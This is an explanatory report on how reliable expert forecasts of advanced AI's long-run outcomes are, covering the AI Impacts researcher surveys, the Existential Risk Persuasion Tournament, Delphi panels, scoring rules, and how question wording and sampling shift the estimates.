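# How reliable are expert forecasts of advanced AI's long-run outcomes, and how far do the outcomes depend on choices not yet made?

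## What an expert's probability for the outcome of AI means

Forecasts of advanced AI's long-run outcomes are numerical estimates of how AI development will turn out for humanity. "Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Researchers get these estimates mainly by surveying people who know the subject, or by running tournaments in which forecasters argue with one another and compete for prizes. Other estimates come from books, interviews and prediction websites. The estimates that attract the most attention are probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death, which many people call "p(doom)".

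In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the results on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. No one can settle which group was nearer the truth until 2100, long after any decision that might have depended on the answer. It is easier to establish what the two groups meant by their numbers, and that has to come first.

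### The range of outcomes

An expert's probability of catastrophe is one part of a distribution over possible outcomes, so we cannot tell from it alone whether the expert expects AI to go well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among its possible long-run impacts on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as extinction). About 64% put a non-zero probability on both extremes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half gave at least 5% to extremely bad ones.

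The bad end of the scale holds several different events:

- **Extinction.** In the XPT this meant a human population below 5,000, so a few surviving settlements would still count.
- **Permanent loss of control.** People survive, perhaps in large numbers, but never again decide their own future. Grace and colleagues covered this case by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
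- **Mass death.** A great many people die and the survivors may rebuild. The XPT set the bar at more than 10% of humans dying within five years. The review *Extinction of the human species* also cites a much lower threshold of 10 million lives or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader term, "existential catastrophe", for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These categories only partly overlap. If eight billion people lived on under machines they could never overrule, that would count under Ord's definition and the ESPAI question but meet neither XPT threshold. A war started by AI that killed a billion people within five years would be a catastrophe in the XPT, but it would not meet Ord's definition if humanity recovered.

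### Two people who both say 10%

Several published estimates are near 10% but refer to quite different things. One comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over repeated rounds.

| Source | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, as Hadshar cites him | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 |
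| Grace and colleagues, median | 10% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through human inability to control AI | None |
| XPT, median AI expert | 12% | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 10%, for 18 of the 24 risks | Harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 |

One person could hold all four beliefs without contradiction. The XPT's threshold for catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, a tenth of the world's roughly eight billion people and 800 times the million deaths in the last row. Financial loss alone could meet the last row's threshold.

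The deadline in a forecast matters nearly as much as the event. The XPT superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many well-known figures have no date. The advocacy paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a 20% probability of AI turning out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10–25% probability of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation specifies a date or a number of deaths, so a reader cannot directly compare the two figures with each other or with the XPT medians.

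Estimates can also change when they are repeated. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six over a hundred years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports this as a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower event with an earlier deadline. The same paper lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10–20%. Finding the question an expert originally answered is safer than trusting a list.

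### Probability as degree of belief

An insurer who says that 3% of a city's drivers will have an accident this year is describing a frequency, and can count the accidents afterwards. Extinction allows no such count. The XPT expert's 3% is a degree of belief: a measure of how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. An urn makes this concrete. Imagine 100 balls, three of them red. Someone whose degree of belief in extinction by 2100 is 3% thinks it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at the first try. (For ordinary events a fair betting price would serve just as well, but nobody could collect on this bet.)

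Under that definition, an event that can happen only once can still have a probability. Two Princeton researchers largely accept this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, though they are otherwise severe critics of these forecasts. They recall a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds. The stakeout is a single event, but Holmes can calculate the number because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts are a real example. Scientists have observed thousands of small ones, and by modelling how frequency falls with size, they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record.

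Critics argue that AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to take a base rate, and no trusted model of the process. That leaves only judgement, which they regard as guesswork. This is a serious objection to relying on the numbers, but it does not make them meaningless. Two people with different evidence or starting assumptions can give 3% and 0.38% for the same outcome without either making a mistake in logic. Each figure is one person's degree of belief, so a reader needs to know what it is based on.

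A single probability can also leave out how unsure the forecaster is. A forecaster who finds a sceptic's 0.1% and a pessimist's 10% equally credible could average them and report about 5%, even though neither the sceptic's argument nor the pessimist's supports that figure. Someone confident in a model that yields 5% would report the same figure.

### How to grade a probability

Forecasters whose questions resolve quickly can build a track record. One test of that record is calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who gives every day the average chance of rain may pass it without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

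Scoring rules grade each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and the best possible value is zero. Here is how the two XPT medians would fare:

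| Forecast | Brier, no extinction | Brier, extinction | Log, no extinction | Log, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | −0.03 | −3.5 |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.9924 | −0.004 | −5.6 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules are both proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they truly believe. Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and result, a forecaster who believes 3% would expect a penalty of 0.058 for reporting 3% but only 0.03 for reporting 0%, so she would score better by misreporting her belief. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The same forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.0291 for reporting 3% and 0.0300 for reporting 0%. The logarithmic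 rule punishes misplaced certainty far more harshly. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

The table also shows that one result would be weak evidence about which forecast was more accurate. If humanity is still here in 2100, the 0.38% forecast scores better than the 3% forecast under either rule, but by less than a thousandth of a point on the Brier scale. Survival would have been likely whether the risk was 0.38%, 3% or even 10%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy. For its long-range questions, the XPT fell back on reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

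### Whose belief, and about what

When a forecast has no score, people tend to judge it by the forecaster's credentials. A domain expert's credential is knowledge of the subject. Those in the XPT typically came from academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). A superforecaster's credential is a record of accurate predictions across subjects, in tournaments whose questions resolve soon.

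Neither expertise in AI nor skill at forecasting fully qualifies someone to answer a question about extinction in 2100. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research but not, as far as anyone knows, unusually good at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents survey evidence that many skilled machine-learning researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are also the least worried. Reading the arguments may have persuaded the others, or people who were already worried may have sought the arguments out, and it is hard to tell which from a survey of this kind. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the tournament, acknowledge in *Subjective-probability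 forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that there are limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

Predicting when machines will be able to do every task is also different from predicting whether the results will be good. The 2023 ESPAI asked about the two separately. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, while its question about good and bad impacts assumed that HLMI would exist. A person may be optimistic or fearful about HLMI whether they expect it in five years or in a century.

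Many catastrophe estimates combine the probability that advanced AI arrives with the probability that it causes a catastrophe. The XPT's question about extinction by 2100 did not specify whether advanced AI would exist by then, so a low answer could reflect confidence that it would be safe or doubt that it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100. This rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The same assumption raised the median for domain experts from 2% to 6%. Anyone who comes to expect the technology sooner should therefore raise their estimate for a fixed date, even if their view of its dangers has not changed.

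The outcome also depends on what people do about the technology, which most estimates account for only implicitly. An unconditional estimate averages over everything people might choose to do, including whether they regulate, whether they race or slow down, and what kind of system they build. A conditional estimate is the probability of the outcome given a stated choice. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave conditional estimates. If business continues as usual, they put 18 of the 24 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030; with pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%.

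The wording of a question can also blur this boundary. Organisers of a Harvard event adapted an ESPAI question on extinction and disempowerment, adding the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but nobody can tell how much the added word contributed.

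Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a decision-maker can learn little from a probability of 20% alone about whether a particular course of action would change it. A government given a forecast of 3% needs to know whether to trust the number and which choices, including its own, the forecaster assumed.

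## Surveys of AI researchers, and how wording and sampling move the answers

Researchers have polled experts on the arrival of human-level machines since at least 2009. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2012–13 poll that already used the term "high-level machine intelligence". Their median respondent expected a 50% chance of such machines around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts began the ESPAI in 2016 and has since repeated it three times with almost the same questions, so readers can track opinion over eight years. It also words some questions differently for different respondents. One change of wording has moved the answers by more than half a century, much more than eight years of progress in AI has.

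### From individual answers to one date

For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, rather than picking experts by reputation. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced. They offered each person $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The 2,778 people who replied were 15% of those with a working address.

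The survey software gave each person a random selection of the questions, and a random version of some of them. This kept the survey short. Because chance alone decided who saw which version, a large gap between the answers of groups that saw different versions almost certainly comes from the wording. Random selection also reduced the number of answers to each question, which can be mistaken for evasion. Only 774 people gave usable answers about the automation of all occupations because the software gave most people other questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

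When a question is about timing, each person gives three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one adjustable number for its shape and another for its time scale. They then average everyone's curves. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to HLMI within *t* years, the pooled forecast of *N* people is

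*F*(*t*) = [*F₁*(*t*) + *F₂*(*t*) + … + *F_N*(*t*)] / *N*

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI an 80%, a 60% and a 10% chance of being feasible by 2047. The pooled chance is 50%, so the headline date is 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI more likely than not by then. People who answer "never" stay in the average: for 2023 the team entered their answer as 100 million years.

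Averaging the curves is one of several ways to combine the answers, and AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse them. Whatever the method, a large sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the average respondent believes. The margin of error around the 2023 curve is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people replied, but their individual forecasts were as scattered as before.

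### Four rounds of results

| Round | People in the results | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Median catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 5% (extremely bad long-run outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% (extinction or similar disempowerment) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (same question as 2022) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% (same question as 2022) |

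AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059, while the later journal paper gives 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the paper also describes the same forecast as 37 years away, which would be 2059.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents seem to have changed their minds. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six in 2023, but that did not produce the jump. Within the 2023 round, forecasts from people who had published at the two original conferences differed by about three months from those of the other respondents.

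AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents, but the forecasts here come from press accounts. The fullest is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues and received 2,052 replies. It then removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

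On the general question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the 2024 median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers. Across all versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and a mean of 18%, but reports 1,489 answers to this question alone. Portfolio gives 1,489 as the total for three versions, which is more plausible because only about half of the respondents received the general version in 2023.

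### The good outcomes

The ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of HLMI covers the whole range of outcomes in five levels, though the survey's best-known numbers concern disaster. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the medians for 2016, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the medians and means for 2023. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts first sampled from. They received 524 replies to 2,652 invitations (20%).

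| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2016 median | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

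The medians in a column do not add up to 100% because each row has its own median respondent, but the means do. In 2023 the mean probabilities were 52% for the two good outcomes combined and 27% for the two bad ones, so on average, respondents thought a good result about twice as likely as a bad one. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents.

Many of the optimists were also worried, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. A headline could accurately state either that most AI researchers expect AI to go well or that most of them (58%) see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

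Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner, but they became less worried about it. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%. Over the longer term, enthusiasm has declined more than fear has grown. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

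Other polls have found a similar mixture of optimism and concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2022 poll of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

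### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI, which concerns every task, and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| Round | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
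|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations should be close to zero. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and supervising juniors. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and every other. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect AI that is better at everything to go mostly unused for generations. Even that odd scenario would not reconcile the answers, because both questions concern when automation becomes feasible, not when it is adopted.

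Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the two questions got different answers. They point to two differences in presentation. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind employers, unions and licensing boards, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

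AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that researchers gave for all tasks in 2023 than to the 93 years for all occupations. The answer for tasks may therefore better reflect what researchers see in their own work. This is only weak support for the earlier date, because progress to date may be a poor guide to the last and hardest part, and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

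People can quote the same survey to argue that advanced AI is near (2042) or remote (2098). Trends are safer to quote than dates if the wording stays fixed, but they can also conflict. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. Since 2022, both have moved earlier.

### Years first or probabilities first

AI Impacts also splits respondents by the form of its timing questions. It asks half of them in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups are describing points on the same kind of curve, so the form of the question should not affect the answers.

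In 2023, people who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while people who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. People who supplied probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two halves, and it depends on AI Impacts having divided its respondents equally between the two forms of the question. Using only one form would have made the date seven years earlier, and using only the other would have made it ten years later. The change since 2022 is better supported. Among people who gave years in both rounds, the expected wait for an even chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17.

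### Three ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts wrote three versions of its question on extinction or permanent disempowerment and gave each respondent one. The 2023 results for each version were as follows.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Deadline | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 51% |
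| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second row's median is twice the first's, although the event it describes cannot be more likely. If people lose control of AI and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so every event that counts in the second row also counts in the first. A concrete story about losing control may be easier to believe than the bare statement that AI advances cause extinction. The second row's median was also 10% in 2022.

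The contradiction is so large mainly because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of people giving at least 10% differs by only four percentage points between the first two rows, but it is below half in the first row and above half in the second. In the first row, 47% of people gave 10% or more, and the median of 5% means that at least half gave 5% or less, so at most 3% gave an answer in between. With so few answers between 5% and 10%, a small change of opinion can double the median.

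The same thing probably explains much of the increase in 2024, when the median on the general question went from 5% to 10%. Concern rose by much less than this doubling suggests. Across the three versions combined, the share giving at least 10% went from about 47% in 2023, weighting each version by its number of respondents, to 51% in 2024.

More fundamentally, people who say 5% may not mean anything like one in twenty. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which the organisers of the XPT asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Some graduates first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million.

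In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, gives several reasons for thinking that AI researchers are not making this mistake. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which can hardly be attempts to express tiny probabilities. And people who had thought more about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, did not give lower numbers. These are good arguments against a rounding error, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no number in mind and chose 5% as a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I would not rule it out". Nobody has published the lightning experiment with AI researchers as subjects, and Grace notes that, as far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once.

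She also concedes that it is unclear what respondents fear. The question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some respondents' written comments mention dangers other than extinction. News reports that shorten the result to "the risk of extinction" may therefore describe a fear that many respondents do not have.

### The people who did not reply

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. These rates are ordinary for large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. Even so, if researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer questions about its future, the survey will exaggerate how much the field worries.

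In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but people with that view may have been more likely to reply. If they were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only half of the researchers invited, and the true median could be below 5%. For them to make up only a quarter, they would have to be about four times as likely to reply. A modest bias could therefore undermine the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk, but the bias would have to be very large for those who see such a risk to be a small minority.

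AI Impacts has checked for bias in several ways, including looking up public career information for random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Response rates therefore vary enough to matter, at least between occupations, but this biases the risk estimates only if the groups also hold different opinions. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, and they expected HLMI about 11 years sooner. This evidence suggests that a perfectly balanced sample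 would give slightly higher risk estimates.

Career data can't be used to tell whether people didn't take part because of their opinions. For that, AI Impacts relies mainly on the vagueness of the invitation and on what people did after opening the survey. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, and most of them would not yet have reached a mention of extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 2022 survey, because only 73% of the people who started it finished.

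In the 2023 survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is the most persuasive evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce that median. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were committed AI safety researchers.

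Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a higher median of 9%. The paper's appendix also contains an apparent difference that is much larger, but the figures behind it conflict. Among those who had thought a lot, 71% gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. The median listed for both groups on that question is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. This comparison should not be used until someone explains the discrepancy.

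### The people AI Impacts could not invite

Everyone on the mailing list has published at an academic venue, but the companies that build the most capable systems now publish less at such venues than they used to. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors therefore expect researchers at these companies to be underrepresented. Comparing industry with academia does not resolve this, because "industry" includes many firms that have never trained a leading model.

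Evidence from inside those companies is mostly anecdotal. SMARTmania describes video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they aren't good evidence of what a typical employee believes.

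Selection also happens earlier, when people decide whether to become AI researchers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two Princeton critics of AI risk forecasts, hold that selection inflates the estimates. One possible reason is that people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to make a career of it than those who expect it to fizzle out. People have to believe in AI's power to fear it, so the field would end up with a larger share of fearful people than an equally well-informed group of outsiders.

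Selection could as easily work in the other direction. Someone who thought AI had a good chance of killing everyone might refuse to help build it, and people whose salaries and reputations depend on a technology have reasons to think well of it. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism would make the forecast dates earlier, and might raise or lower the estimates of danger. In 2023, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, which suggests that many find the public's fears exaggerated.

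Among surveyed researchers with at least five years in their current field, 54% gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more, compared with 48% of those with at least twenty years. People who chose AI long before the current boom are thus a little less worried than the rest. This is the one sign in the surveys that the boom may have attracted believers in very powerful AI, though a weak one, because the difference is small and older researchers may simply be harder to alarm.

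AI Impacts' checks on non-response cannot detect this kind of selection, because respondents and non-respondents had all chosen to work on AI. Measuring it would require asking the same questions of people outside the field who had studied the arguments just as carefully.

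## Tournaments and expert panels

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey spend about 15 minutes answering the questions alone. In structured elicitation, organisers may give participants weeks or months, ask for written reasons, let them challenge one another's arguments, pay for good forecasts, or ask the same question again later. They can also recruit people from outside AI research, whom a survey of AI researchers excludes, and have them study the arguments.

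The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* followed the Delphi method in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, each expert rated the risks anonymously, read the others' reasoning and then revised their ratings, over three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. The experts' priorities still differed widely afterwards. When they named their top three concerns, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

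### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, required far more of its 169 participants, who were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's post reverses these two numbers, probably by mistake, since it also counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered the AI questions.) Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists. The others specialized in different dangers, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics.

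Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, then refined them and their written reasons in discussion with a team. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. Most of the questions were about events well before 2100. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers mostly paid for other things. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events on the way to a disaster (such as a limited nuclear exchange), and good guesses about what other participants would say.

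These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. Over the same deadlines, the gap in percentage points grew from almost nothing to 2.6. A writer could therefore use the same data to present the two groups as far apart or fairly close.

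AI was also the subject on which experts and superforecasters differed most in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons too, so part of the disagreement about AI may come from a broader disagreement about how fragile civilisation is.

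Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because some people would survive a nuclear war in bunkers or on remote islands, whereas a hostile AI could hunt them down. Despite the low estimates, AI received the largest share from both groups when Hadshar and the institute compared how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

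### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. If one group had known something the other did not, the discussion should have brought their forecasts closer together.

The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the results described slow exchanges in comment threads, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the arguments too thinly across the 59 questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might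 go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though they were only a fraction of the total.

But more time and better focus do not seem to be enough to bring forecasters into agreement. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most kept their earlier views. It later had worried and sceptical forecasters work together to find the questions that divided them, but *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other.

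The medians also reflect who took part and who stayed. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, as one reader of the results suggested, and so may have found stories about extinction easier to accept, but nobody has tested this.

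The answer format is another concern, because asking for odds greatly lowered college graduates' estimates of AI risk. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker among superforecasters would change their forecasts by a factor of nearly a thousand.

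### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, held experts accountable by having them forecast precise events with deadlines, then waiting to see what happened. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the event is human extinction. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. They also applied it to the effects of Covid policies, which pose a similar problem because nobody can observe the same epidemic in the same country both with and without a lockdown.

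In the XPT, reciprocal scoring covered the forecasts for years after 2030 and worked as follows:

1. Each forecaster gave their own probability for the event.
2. They also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say.
3. The organisers compared these predictions with the forecasts people actually gave, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores.

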